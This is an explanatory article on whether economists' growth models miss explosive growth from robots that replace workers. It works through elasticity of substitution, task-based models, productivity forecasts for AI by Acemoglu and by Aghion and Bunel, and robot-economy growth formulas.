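# Do economists' growth models miss explosive growth from robots that replace workers?

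## What do "complement", "substitute" and "explosive growth" mean in a growth model?

Explosive growth means the world economy expanding by 30% a year or more, about ten times as fast as it does now. Most economists doubt that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause it. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimates that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over a decade. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the general public, and the median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year. But in a 2024 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that most of economists' standard growth models imply explosive growth once factories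 can manufacture labour. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do all the mental work people do.) Much of the disagreement is about whether machines "complement" workers or "substitute" for them, and both words have exact meanings in a growth model.

### Output from workers and machines

A growth model starts from a production function, a formula that turns an economy's inputs into its output. A simple one is

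Y = A × F(K, L)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L is labour. The multiplier A is total factor productivity, or TFP: output per unit of all inputs combined. Nobody observes A directly. Economists infer its growth from whatever growth in output more labour and capital do not explain. They usually also assume constant returns to scale. If a country builds a second copy of every factory and staffs it with a second set of equally good workers, its output doubles.

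Doubling only the machines raises output much less. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives the example of handing out more and more good laptops around the world. The first ones make people more productive, but eventually nobody is left to use another. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. In one common production function, capital has an exponent of about one third, roughly its share of national income, so doubling the machines raises output by only about 26%.

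Diminishing returns are the reason a fixed workforce limits growth. Suppose an economy reinvests a fraction s of its output each year and loses a fraction δ of its capital to wear. Its capital then changes by

sY − δK

each year. Because output rises less than in proportion to capital, the first term grows more slowly than the second. Sooner or later all investment goes into replacing worn-out machines, and growth stops. Something else has to keep the economy growing, and in the standard model it is technology that makes each worker count for more. In the developed world that technology has advanced by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution, according to Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theoretical literature.

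Davidson calls an input "accumulable" if more output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable because people can invest output in new machines. Labour used to be accumulable too, when more food meant more people. In developed countries this stopped around 1880, when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Shulman's argument depends on robots making labour accumulable again. If a robot can do a person's job, investment can increase the labour supply just as it increases the number of lathes. How much this raises growth depends on how well the robots substitute for people.

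### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). Suppose the price of machines falls by 1% relative to wages. If firms respond by using σ% more machines per worker, the elasticity is σ. The usual formula holds that number constant, and so bears the name CES, for constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

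Here a is the weight on capital, and the formula omits productivity terms. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, but its limit there is the Cobb–Douglas function, K^a × L^(1−a).

When σ is 0, the inputs are like left and right shoes, to use Trammell and Korinek's example: extra left shoes are worth nothing without matching right ones. When σ is below one, the inputs are complements, and plenty of one is of limited use without more of the other. When σ is above one, they are substitutes, and more of one can make up for less of the other. When σ is infinite, they are perfect substitutes, and firms buy whichever is cheaper for the work it does.

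With equal weights (a = ½), one unit of machines and one unit of labour produce one unit of output. If machines then increase a hundredfold while labour stays fixed, the rise in output depends heavily on σ. For σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, the sum inside the brackets is ½ × 1/100 + ½ × 1 = 0.505, and output is 1/0.505, or 1.98. The same steps give the other rows.

| σ | Output with 100 times the machines | Output with 10,000 times the machines | Machines' share of income at 100 times |
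|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 50% |
| 2 | 30.25 | 2,550 | 91% |

With σ at 0.5, the first hundredfold increase in machines nearly doubles output, and the second adds almost nothing because output can never pass 2. With σ at 1, output has no upper limit, but every tenfold rise in output takes a hundredfold rise in machines. With σ at 2, the returns to machines still diminish at first, but they level off well above zero. Investment in machines can then keep an economy growing without more people or better technology, as long as the economy saves enough to add machines faster than they wear out.

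With no labour, a hundred units of machines produce 25 units of output at σ = 2 and nothing at σ = 1 or below. This is why Davidson stresses that an elasticity above one is a weaker condition than perfect substitution. It requires only that some amount of capital, perhaps a very large amount, can replace a worker completely.

Today's economy looks more like the top row. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites the economist Alwyn Young's estimate that the elasticity between capital and labour is 0.4 to 0.5. That estimate is based on machines that people had already built, and the two sides disagree partly about whether it would still hold once capable robots arrive.

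The last column of the table shows a second effect. When the inputs are complements, the price of the one that becomes plentiful falls so far that its share of income collapses, and nearly all income goes to the scarce one. The same happens with consumer goods. Food does not substitute well for other things, so as farming became more productive, people spent a smaller part of their income on food. The economist William Baumol described this pattern, known as the Baumol effect, in 1967. Activities whose productivity rises quickly, such as agriculture, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly, including many services, tend to grow as a share. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, conclude that growth may be limited less by what an economy does well than by what is essential and hard to improve. With strong complements, output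 in the long run grows only as fast as its slowest-growing input.

An economy can still grow rich under the Baumol effect. As Shulman points out in the 80,000 Hours interview, farming once dominated the economy and has since shrunk to a small part of it, while people became vastly richer. The ceiling on output depends on the scarce input's initial weight. At σ = 0.5, a scarce input with a weight of one half caps output at twice its starting level. A weight of 1% caps it at a hundred times that level, so the economy would go through an enormous boom before reaching the ceiling.

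### Substitution within a task and between tasks

The example so far treats "machines" and "labour" as two single inputs and uses one number to describe how they combine. That number mixes two separate questions, whether a machine can replace a person at a given task and whether more of one task can make up for less of another.

Task-based models keep them apart. In the version that Jones and Tonetti use, the output of each task is a plain sum:

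output of a task = (machine productivity × machines) + (worker productivity × workers)

Within the task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and firms use whichever costs less per unit of work. A CES formula then combines the tasks into total output, with an elasticity of substitution below one, so every task is necessary. Low output in one task limits total output, however much the other tasks produce. Economists call such a task a weak link.

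A restaurant might have two equally important tasks, cooking and serving, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. Robots take over the kitchen and cook a hundred times as much. They have completely replaced the cooks, so they are substitutes for labour at that task. But the restaurant's output rises only to 1.98 times its old level, because the waiters cannot keep up. If the former cooks become waiters, output reaches about 3.9 times its old level and stalls there. The robots have made waiters more valuable, so an economist looking at the restaurant as a whole would describe machines and labour as complements.

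If the robots also serve, again at a hundred times the old rate, output grows a hundredfold because both tasks have grown that much. The elasticity between cooking and serving has not changed, but it no longer matters because neither task is scarce relative to the other. Machines and people are now perfect substitutes in the economy as a whole, even though cooking and serving are still complements.

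Robots can both substitute for workers and complement them in the same model. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour isn't fixed either. In a task-based model it depends on which tasks machines can do, and Jones and Tonetti note that it differs from the elasticity between tasks as soon as firms can move tasks from people to machines. A low elasticity measured in past data could therefore be followed by a very high one if machines come to do everything.

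Whether machines must do every task for growth to explode depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When it is below one, Aghion and colleagues find that automating only a fraction of tasks does not make growth explode, because the labour needed for the remaining tasks limits growth. When it is exactly one, automating a large enough fraction can be enough, provided that machines also do enough of the research. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, takes the first case as the realistic one. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert, and growth picks up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of these "weak links", the tasks that hold back output. Shulman suspects that many objections to explosive growth assume, without saying so, that some task will still need people.

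### Explosive growth and singularity

The threshold of 30% a year comes from Davidson, who applies it to gross world product, the output of all countries together. At 3% a year, roughly today's rate, output doubles in about 23 years. At 30%, it doubles in a little over two and a half years and is nearly fourteen times as large after a decade. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, tighten the definition by requiring output in a year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries, such as an economy that loses 40% of its output in a disaster and then grows by 30%, which leaves it 22% below its old peak.

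The threshold concerns speed only. Growth models also differ in the shape of the path they predict, and there are three to keep apart.

Growth can be fast and steady. If machines can do all the work and each machine builds new ones at a constant rate, output grows by the same percentage every year, which may be above or below 30%.

The growth rate can also keep rising if the machines themselves keep improving. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that double their numbers in the first year, triple them in the second, and so on. Output is finite at every date, but the growth rate has no upper limit. Aghion and colleagues call this a "Type I" growth explosion. It can start slowly. A growth rate that starts at 3% and itself rises by 2% a year (to 3.06% after the first year) takes about 116 years to reach 30%.

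The third path is a singularity in the mathematical sense, which Aghion and colleagues call "Type II": output becomes infinite at a finite date. This happens when growth speeds up fast enough with the size of the economy. In the simplest case the growth rate is proportional to output,

dY/dt = c × Y²

so that every time output doubles, the growth rate doubles too and the next doubling takes half as long. Starting from growth of 3% a year, the first doubling takes about 17 years, the second about 8, the third about 4. The intervals add up to a finite sum, and the formula gives infinite output after 33 years. Popular writing blurs this distinction, since some authors who name a date for "the singularity" mean the start of ever-rising growth and others mean the date of the infinity itself.

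Critics have distrusted the models because no real economy will produce an infinite amount of anything. Davidson answers that every growth model applies only within some range, and that several models with explosive growth never reach infinity. The example above supports his first point, because growth passes 30% a year after about 30 years, when output is only about ten times its starting level. Explosive growth could therefore happen even if physical limits ruled out everything the formula predicts after that. Shulman also assumes, in the 80,000 Hours interview, that natural resources would end the boom at some point.

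## Why do most economists' models treat AI as a complement to workers?

Most economists who model AI assume that machines and workers remain complements overall, or that some tasks will always need people. Nearly all their evidence for this comes from an economy in which machines needed people for some tasks, and much of the dispute is about whether it still applies to machines that can work without people.

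### Steady growth and a steady labour share

In 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor observed that in industrial economies, output per person grows at a roughly constant rate in the long run and workers receive a roughly constant share of output. Trammell and Korinek call these "Kaldor facts" cornerstones of growth theory. They have held up well across countries and decades, and economists build growth models to reproduce them. In the American private business sector, labour's share averaged 65% between 1950 and 2023, according to Jones and Tonetti.

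Machines' share of income has held steady, which is hard to reproduce in a model. Suppose machines start with a third of all income, and the number of machines per worker grows by 2% a year, or about sevenfold in a century. In the CES formula, the ratio of machines' income to workers' income changes in proportion to (K/L)^ρ. If σ is 2, the ratio rises by a factor of 2.7, and machines end the century with 57% of income. If σ is 0.5, the ratio falls by a factor of seven, and they end with about 6%.

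Economists avoid the problem either by setting σ to exactly one, which keeps the shares constant, or by assuming that technology raises the work each person does by the same 2% a year. In the second case, the stock of machines grows no faster than this "effective" labour, so the shares stay constant whatever σ is.

Complementarity can explain why new technology multiplies the work of people and not of machines. When σ is below one, scarce labour holds back output, so technology that multiplies people's work is the most profitable kind to develop. Trammell and Korinek take this argument from a 2003 paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu. If σ were above one, firms would gain more by improving machines, growth would speed up and labour's share would fall. Two centuries of fairly steady growth therefore look like evidence that machines and people are complements.

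Trammell and Korinek also counter this argument by noting that steady growth is the exception over a longer period. World growth accelerated with the Industrial Revolution, and they write that "we have no reason to insist that it cannot accelerate again". Both Kaldor facts would stop holding if machines could do all the work, so the facts describe a world without such machines and cannot show that nobody will build them.

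The steady shares may also hide much replacement of workers by machines. When Jones and Tonetti split American productivity growth since 1950 into two parts, the part that multiplies labour grew by 2.3% a year and the part that multiplies capital shrank by 1.0% a year. Machines did not get worse, but in their model they kept taking over tasks. Each time, the existing capital was spread across more tasks and workers concentrated on fewer, which raised measured productivity per worker and lowered it per machine. In the national accounts, a technology that takes over people's tasks can therefore look like one that makes people more productive.

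### Measured elasticities

Economists have also estimated σ directly. A common method is to look at how the number of machines per worker varies with the wage w relative to the cost of renting capital r:

log(K/L) = constant + σ × log(w/r) + a term for changes in technology

Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 such estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close to the value of one that almost all central-bank models assume for convenience. But less precise estimates tended to be larger, which suggests that researchers were more likely to publish large ones. Correcting for this bias reduced the average to 0.5. It fell to 0.3 when the team gave more weight to studies with better methods, such as those that compare industries instead of countries and use data on the cost of capital as well as wages. The upper end of the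 95% confidence interval was 0.6.

Besides Young's 0.4 to 0.5, Jones and Tonetti cite a recent estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval. Both ranges are well below one. If they hold for robots, even the common assumption of σ = 1 overstates how easily robots can replace workers.

There is good reason to doubt that these estimates hold for robots, because they measure how firms choose among machines they can already buy. A farm facing higher wages may buy a bigger tractor, but if every tractor on the market needs a driver, the data cannot show how many drivers the farm would replace with driverless tractors. Inventing a driverless tractor changes the range of choices, and that change belongs in the technology term of the equation above, not in σ.

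Trammell and Korinek describe a model in which the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour changes abruptly. Firms can use capital either as equipment for workers or as robots that do the workers' jobs. While wages are low, nobody builds robots because they cost more than they are worth, and an economist studying this economy would measure an elasticity of exactly one for decades. Once there is enough equipment per worker, wages are high enough to make robots profitable, even if the robots have not improved. From then on, capital and labour are perfect substitutes at the margin.

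Economists can answer that some past machines did work without operators. Jones and Tonetti mention lift operators, typists and travel agents, many of whose tasks machines and software now do. The history behind the estimates includes these replacements, and the elasticity still came out below one, because plenty of other work remained for people. That is good evidence that replacing people in some jobs, even completely, need not make machines a substitute for labour in general, but nobody has data from an economy in which machines could do every job.

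### Computers' share of income

Computers are a closer precedent for AI than tractors. A chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet Jones and Tonetti found that computers' share of American private business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on computers as the price fell. Instead, the price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as a model with σ below one predicts. The figures come from official data published in 2024, so they miss most of the recent investment in AI.

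Shulman replies in the 80,000 Hours interview that computers have been able to do only a small part of the economy's work. They started with arithmetic, which people do slowly and badly, and eliminated the job of human "computer". The world now does billions of times as much arithmetic, but this is not worth billions of times those workers' wages, because other kinds of work did not grow with it. By contrast, doubling a country's population roughly doubles output or better once the country has built enough capital for the extra people, because people do every kind of job.

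Shulman estimates that each doubling of computing power has brought the computer industry about a fifth of a doubling in revenue. He expects this to rise towards a full doubling, or more, as computers become able to do a larger share of tasks.

He also argues that computers' total computing power was small. He considers an H100, an AI chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars, comparable to a human brain in computing power. Adding ten million of these chips in a year to a world with 8 billion human brains raises the total by only about 0.1%. Earlier computers were more like the brains of ants or flukeworms, so he is not surprised that doubling their number did not double the economy.

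The argument about tasks is stronger. A small total can explain why computers added little to output, but not why their share of income fell while their power grew so much. The limited range of tasks they could do explains that fall. Economists can test Shulman's account, which implies that computers' share of income should rise as AI takes on more kinds of work. If it keeps falling, he is probably wrong about how easily computers replace people.

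### Forecasts for the next ten years

The best-known low forecast depends very little on the elasticity of substitution. Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* estimates how much AI will raise TFP over ten years, using a version of Hulten's theorem. For small changes, the gain in TFP is the share of GDP that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving in that share. If tasks that make up 5% of GDP become 10% cheaper, the economy gets about 0.5% more output from the same inputs. How well one task can substitute for another barely matters when the changes are this small.

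The calculation has four inputs, which Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, set out before replacing three of them with their own:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks in which using AI is profitable | 23% | 50% |
| Average saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs in exposed tasks | 57% | 57% |
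| Gain in TFP over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

A task counts as exposed if AI could greatly reduce the time it takes. Acemoglu puts exposed tasks at 19.9% of GDP, based on a 2023 study of language models, the technology behind chatbots. But firms will not use AI everywhere they could. A study of computer vision found that, at current costs, it would be worth using in only 23% of the tasks it could do. Applying that share to the 19.9% leaves tasks that make up 4.6% of GDP.

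Acemoglu estimates the saving on those tasks from two studies, in which AI raised the productivity of customer service staff by 14% and of analysts by 40%. He averages these to get a 27% saving in labour costs. Labour makes up only 57% of the cost of the tasks, so total costs fall by about 15%. Multiplying this by 4.6% gives 0.7%.

The April 2024 draft of *The simple macroeconomics of AI* put the result at 0.71% over the decade, or about 0.07% a year. It then lowered this to less than 0.55% because some tasks will be harder for AI to learn, especially those that depend on context and have no objective measure of success. The published version gives a ceiling of 0.66%.

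Aghion and Bunel's result is almost ten times as high, at 0.68 percentage points a year, with a range of 0.07 to 1.24. The biggest difference is their exposure figure of 60%, which comes from a study that looked at the abilities jobs require instead of at individual tasks. They also object that the 23% figure assumes the cost of using AI won't fall for a decade. Computing costs have been falling by about 22% a year, and at that rate AI would be profitable to use in about half of the exposed tasks by the end of the period.

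They checked their answer against earlier technologies. If AI has the same effect as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, annual productivity growth will rise by 1.3 percentage points. If it matches the American computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, the rise will be 0.8 points. *Miracle or Myth*, a paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses a more detailed model of how industries buy from one another. Its main estimates are that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual growth in total factor productivity (TFP).

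Critics accuse Acemoglu of assuming that AI will stay at its 2023 level. In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, Byrnes (2025), who works on AI safety, complains that Acemoglu's paper assumes, without discussion, that no technique far beyond today's language models will appear in the next ten years, although such models did not exist ten years earlier. Byrnes allows that the assumption might be right but says the paper should have stated it prominently. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the paper claims to cover all of AI's macroeconomic effects but leaves out the most important ones.

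The complaint that Acemoglu's estimate holds AI's capabilities fixed is fair. AI has become far more capable since 2023, so what that year's models could do is a poor guide to the whole decade. His low estimate is easier to defend as a forecast of slow adoption. Aghion and Bunel note that electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity, because factories were laid out around a single central drive shaft and firms had to reorganise them before small electric motors were of much use.

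This method could not forecast explosive growth even with the most favourable inputs, so its forecasts are not evidence against it. If AI affected every task, were profitable in all of them and eliminated the whole labour cost, the formula would give a TFP gain of 57% over the decade, or less than six points a year. The formula measures a one-time saving on work the economy already does. TFP also leaves out growth from added inputs, such as the robot labour in Shulman's argument. Aghion and Bunel also leave out AI's effect on research, and they expect the gains they do count to end once the whole economy has adopted AI.

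### False alarms about unemployment

Shulman suspects that economists' history of arguing with the public also affects how they think about AI. People have repeatedly feared that machines would cause mass unemployment. Governments have set up commissions on automation, and John Maynard Keynes expected working hours to fall much further than they did. Economists correctly answered that people who lost one job would move to another and that total output would rise, and they have to teach this again to each new class of students.

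Shulman thinks this has given them an "allergic reaction" to the idea of AI that can do every job. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, who trained as an economist, said he had encountered the attitude very often. Shulman has met several capable economists who at first ruled out explosive growth and turned out to be imagining AI that still could not do many human jobs. Some later changed their views considerably. Others, when he pressed them to consider AI that could do everything, said it was too different from current technology to be interesting.

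Byrnes blames the words "labour" and "capital". Economists learn to put people in the first category and machines in the second, and to think of capital as something like an injection-moulding machine, which does nothing useful until a person decides what to make with it. Byrnes uses "AGI" to mean AI that can start and run companies, learn new skills and operate unfamiliar robots after a little practice. Such AI resembles labour in most ways, though it isn't flesh and blood.

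Byrnes thinks the two sets of intuitions also lead to contradictory conclusions about price. Economics students learn that more workers do not make labour worthless, because there is always more useful work to do. They also learn that products get cheaper as firms make more of them and gain experience. AGI would be both a worker and a product. Making more of it would lower its production cost, and there would always be work for it, so firms would make still more. He concludes that the market for AGI could never reach equilibrium.

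The evidence for these claims about economists is thin, consisting mainly of conversations and Byrnes's reading of what economists have written about AI. Two people who described themselves as economists, one of them a professor, agreed with him in the comments on his post. The professor said colleagues typically assume AI will always be a tool that people use, and the other wrote that economists "really are brainwashed" about capital.

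Other commenters, who did not give their professions, disagreed. One said that supply and demand can balance at every moment while both keep growing, and that economists are used to such models. This commenter thought economists leave out AI that acts independently and founds companies because they do not expect it to exist, and quoted the economist Tyler Cowen, who regards AI as partly more labour, partly more capital and partly higher total factor productivity. Another pointed out that scepticism about superintelligence is normal throughout academia and that a growing number of economists do study AI that would transform the economy. Byrnes accepted that people in other fields have the same blind spot. He maintained that training in economics contributes to it, but said he might be mistaken about some economists' reasoning.

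The old lesson that displaced workers find new jobs was correct because there was always other work that machines could not do. If machines could do that work too, an economist who still relied on the lesson would be making a mistake. An economist who doubts that such machines will arrive soon is instead making a forecast about technology. Anecdotes cannot show which of these is more common, but surveys in which economists are told to assume very capable AI can help.

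## What happens to growth in a model when robots can replace workers?

If robots can do every job and firms can buy them like other machines, a fixed human workforce no longer limits growth in the standard model. The formula needs only one extra letter:

Y = K^α × (L + R)^(1 − α)

Here K is machines, L is human workers and R is robots. Each robot does the work of one person. The exponent α is about one third, and the formula leaves out technology for now. Without robots, this is the Cobb–Douglas function, in which growth from investment alone dies out.

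### From diminishing to constant returns

Suppose a machine costs one unit of output and a robot costs p units. Firms buy whichever earns more for the money. An extra machine adds αY/K to yearly output, and an extra robot adds (1 − α)Y/(L + R). Robots become worth buying once

K/L > p × α/(1 − α)

which is the condition behind the abrupt switch in Trammell and Korinek's model, in slightly different notation. With α at one third and p at 1, firms start buying robots when there is more than one machine for every two workers.

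From then on, firms buy both in the proportion that keeps their returns equal. Heer and Irmen (2019) insist on this condition in *Automation, Economic Growth, and the Labor Share*. They found it missing from an earlier robot model in Prettner (2019), *A Note on the Implications of Automation for Economic Growth*.

Let V be the total value of machines and robots, K + pR. Once robots far outnumber people, L hardly matters, and equal returns mean that firms hold a share α of V as machines and the rest as robots:

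K = αV and R = (1 − α)V/p

Putting these into the production function gives

Y = (αV)^α × ((1 − α)V/p)^(1 − α) = B × V

where B = α^α × (1 − α)^(1 − α) / p^(1 − α)

The two exponents on V add up to one, so doubling total investment doubles output. Returns don't diminish because each batch of new machines comes with enough robots to operate it. Economists call this an AK model, after the simplest formula in which output is proportional to capital.

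Each year the economy adds sY to V and loses δV to wear, where s is the share of output it saves and δ is the rate of depreciation. Since Y is BV, the stock changes by (sB − δ)V, and both the stock and output grow at the rate

growth = sB − δ

Nothing in this formula falls as the economy gets bigger, so growth continues at the same rate without any new technology.

### How fast the model grows

With α at one third and p at 1, B is about 0.53, and a robot costs just under two years of a worker's pay. The table shows long-run growth with 5% depreciation. The inputs are round numbers, chosen for convenience to illustrate the formula.

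| Price of a robot | Saving 20% of output | Saving 40% | Saving 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 5.6% a year | 16% | 27% |
| ½ unit | 12% | 29% | 45% |
| ¼ unit | 22% | 48% | 75% |

Replacing workers with robots removes the limit on output, but saving and the price of robots determine how fast output grows. In the top left cell, the economy takes about 13 years to double even though robots can do every job. In the top right, it grows 27% a year, doubling about every three years, which is still below the 30% threshold for explosive growth. Halving the price of robots raises B by 59% rather than doubling it, because the economy also has to pay for ordinary machines. If machines and robots lost 20% of their value a year, growth in the top right cell would fall from 27% to 12%.

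Growth can be much faster at first than in the long run. Take an economy that saves 20% of its output and has stopped growing, with eight machines per worker. Robots then become available at one unit each. A worker earns 1.33 units a year, so a robot pays for itself in nine months, while another machine would take twelve years. All new investment therefore goes into robots. Output rises by 23% in the first year, 12% in the fifth and 7% in the tenth, and growth eventually slows to 5.6% a year. Growth is fast at first because a shortage of labour had built up while only people could supply it. This example assumes that robots can use the equipment people left behind and that the robot factories already exist.

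Erdil and Besiroglu put dollars into almost the same formula. They used American figures from 2019 to set the level of technology, gave labour an exponent of 0.7 and ignored depreciation. Growth then reaches 30% a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

They estimated that the computing power to run software as efficient as a human brain costs about $15,000 per worker. At that price an economy needs to save only 20% of its output, which is ordinary for a Western country. If capital depreciated by 30% a year, it would need to save 40%, as some East Asian countries have done.

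The $15,000 figure is the weak point because it depends on one estimate of how much computing a brain does. If a brain does ten times as much, which Erdil and Besiroglu also consider possible, the cost would be $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. They expect falling chip prices to help, since the cost of computing was halving about every two and a half years. But the estimate covers only computing. They mention that industrial robots cost around $100,000 each, but leave this out because mass production could make them much cheaper. If every AI worker needed a body at that price, the required saving rate in their formula would be 83%, and an economy that saved 20% would grow by about 7% a year before depreciation.

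Erdil and Besiroglu also tested what happens when investment takes time to become working machines. An average delay of one year lowers 30% growth to about 24%, and a delay of a little over three years lowers it to about 19%. They consider this effect small compared with the uncertainty about costs and saving. That is reasonable for judging whether growth would speed up greatly, but a delay of a few years is enough to keep an economy below the explosive threshold.

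### Saving and output per machine

The saving rate is unlikely to stay where it is. In the robot economy the return on capital equals B, so if B is 0.53, an investment earns 53% a year before depreciation. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), households choose how much to save, and growth is about ten times as fast in the full-automation scenarios as in the business-as-usual scenario.

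Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, works through the numbers behind that result. Each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year and loses a tenth of its value. With returns that high, households end up investing 56% of output, so growth is 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10, or 18% a year. The rule behind their choice is

growth = (B − δ − impatience)/η

Impatience is 4% a year and η is 2, where η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. In the example with robots at one unit each, the same rule gives a saving rate of 51% and growth of 22%.

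Real savers may behave differently. Trammell and Korinek note that automation moves income from wages to capital, and that people who live mainly off capital currently save more than wage earners. This shift could raise saving, but saving could fall if retirees own most of the capital and want to spend it.

Output per unit of capital, B, is even harder to estimate. Latham-Proença uses 18% annual growth as a benchmark but says he has no credible estimate of B for an economy whose capital includes robots, data centres, power systems, factories and mines. He illustrates how little the benchmark establishes with an economy that invests a quarter of its output and loses 5% of its capital a year, which would need a B of 0.92 to grow that fast. Engineers approach the same quantity from the physical side by estimating how quickly factories could copy themselves.

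### Robots that replace people imperfectly

The derivation treats a robot as a perfect substitute for a worker, but any elasticity of substitution σ above one can keep growth going. In the CES formula, put machines and robots together as capital, with weight a, and hold the human workforce fixed. As capital accumulates, output per unit of capital falls, but never below

a^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

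This floor takes the place of B, so growth lasts if s × a^(1/ρ) is greater than δ.

With equal weights and σ at 2, the floor is 0.25. With 5% depreciation, growth then settles at 10% a year if the economy saves 60% of its output, and at zero if it saves 20%. At σ = 5 the floor is 0.42, and those growth rates rise to 20% and 3.4%. An elasticity just above one therefore removes the ceiling in principle but may not produce any lasting growth. At σ = 1.5, even an economy that saves 60% settles at 2.5% growth.

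The difference between good and perfect substitutes matters more for wages than for growth. A worker whom a robot can replace perfectly earns what the robot earns, however many robots there are. Cheaper robots can lower that wage. In the example above, halving the price of a robot speeds up growth but cuts pay by about a fifth. If robots are good but imperfect substitutes, Trammell and Korinek find that wages rise quickly along with output, because workers still complement the growing number of machines a little. Workers' share of income falls towards zero in both cases.

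Growth may speed up even if robots don't replace people everywhere. Trammell and Korinek consider machines that can build more machines without human help but still need people to produce consumer goods. If machines and people combine in a Cobb–Douglas function to make those goods, with an exponent α of one third on machines, a stock of machines that grows by 27% a year raises consumption by about 8% a year. If machines and people are complements in making those goods, consumption grows only as fast as technology makes people more productive. Trammell and Korinek set the Cobb–Douglas version aside because it depends on an elasticity of substitution of exactly one. One of them has looked for signs of such a boom in the supply chains for robots and computers and found little, though that work is still in progress.

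Even when tasks are complementary, an economy can grow like the robot economy for a while. Korinek and Suh model an economy with many necessary tasks, where people can do all of them and machines can do some. Suppose machines can do 90% of the tasks, and each machine does as much as a worker. Firms need nine machines per worker before they can leave all of those tasks to machines. With fewer, people still do some work that machines could do. Each extra machine then frees a person for the remaining 10%, so it adds as much output as an extra worker would, and output rises in proportion to the total number of machines and workers.

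Growth therefore depends on a race between automation and investment. Capital keeps its full return as long as automation stays ahead, even though some tasks always need people. If investment catches up, people become scarce again and capital has diminishing returns again. In one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, wages collapse because of a burst of automation and recover once firms have built enough machines.

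### A fixed resource

Robots and machines also need land and minerals, which investment cannot increase in the same way. Trammell and Korinek add a fixed resource to the formula:

Y = A × (output of machines, robots and people)^0.95 × (resource)^0.05

Here A is technology, and the exponent of 0.05 is the resource's share of income. Natural resources currently earn less than 5% of income, and the share is not rising noticeably.

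The fixed resource brings back diminishing returns, so growth would eventually stop without better technology, but only after a very long time. Raising the stock of machines and robots a thousandfold lowers output per unit of capital by only 29%. If technology improves at a steady rate, long-run output growth equals that rate divided by 0.05, or 20 times the rate. Technology that improves by 1% a year would therefore support growth of 20% a year. In today's economy, where capital has an exponent of about one third and labour is the fixed input, long-run growth is only 1.5 times the rate of technological progress.

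The resource has a larger effect on wages. When robots are perfect substitutes for workers, each extra robot reduces how much another worker can add to output from the same land, and Trammell and Korinek find that wages fall towards zero when technology improves only the machines.

These results hold only if capital can substitute for scarce land without limit, as in a Cobb–Douglas function. If capital and land are complements instead, land takes a growing share of income and eventually caps output, however many robots there are. Trammell and Korinek doubt that a hard limit will bind in the foreseeable future. The low share of income that goes to natural resources today supports their view, but it cannot show how scarce land or minerals would be in an economy a thousand times as large.

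### Automated research

Robots alone only make more of the same things. If technology also improves, output per unit of capital rises and growth speeds up. With a saving rate of 20%, a robot price of one unit, and technology improving by 2% a year, annual output growth would rise from about 7.6% to about 18% in 35 years. This is a Type I growth explosion, which never reaches a singularity.

Automating research can make technology itself advance faster. Economists often describe research with the equation

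growth rate of A = c × (research effort)^λ / A^β

in which c is a constant, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances, and λ measures how well extra effort pays off. If many researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is below one. The ratio λ/β gives the long-run payoff. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated it at about one third for the American economy, so doubling research effort eventually raises technology by about 25%.

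In an economy where robots do all the production and research, doubling the machines and robots doubles output at the existing level of technology. It also doubles research effort, and the resulting technology raises output by another 25%, to 2.5 times its original level. Because each doubling of inputs more than doubles output, the economy can double its inputs faster the next time, which leads to a singularity. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that this happens even if doubling the machines and robots without new ideas raises output by only about 60%.

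If AI automates research while production still needs people, the feedback is weaker. A 1% improvement in technology raises output by about 1%, so the economy can pay for 1% more research. That research improves technology by only a third of a percent, and each further round adds less. Trammell and Korinek therefore conclude that automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research might not. However, a research boom could still bring the machines that automate production sooner.

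Explosive growth is less likely under other theories of research. Experiments may have to be done one after another, in which case adding researchers can't speed up progress beyond some maximum rate. Companies may also invest less in research if a competitor's next invention would wipe out their profits too soon. If production is fully automated and technology improves at a constant rate, the growth rate would still keep rising, but it wouldn't reach a singularity.

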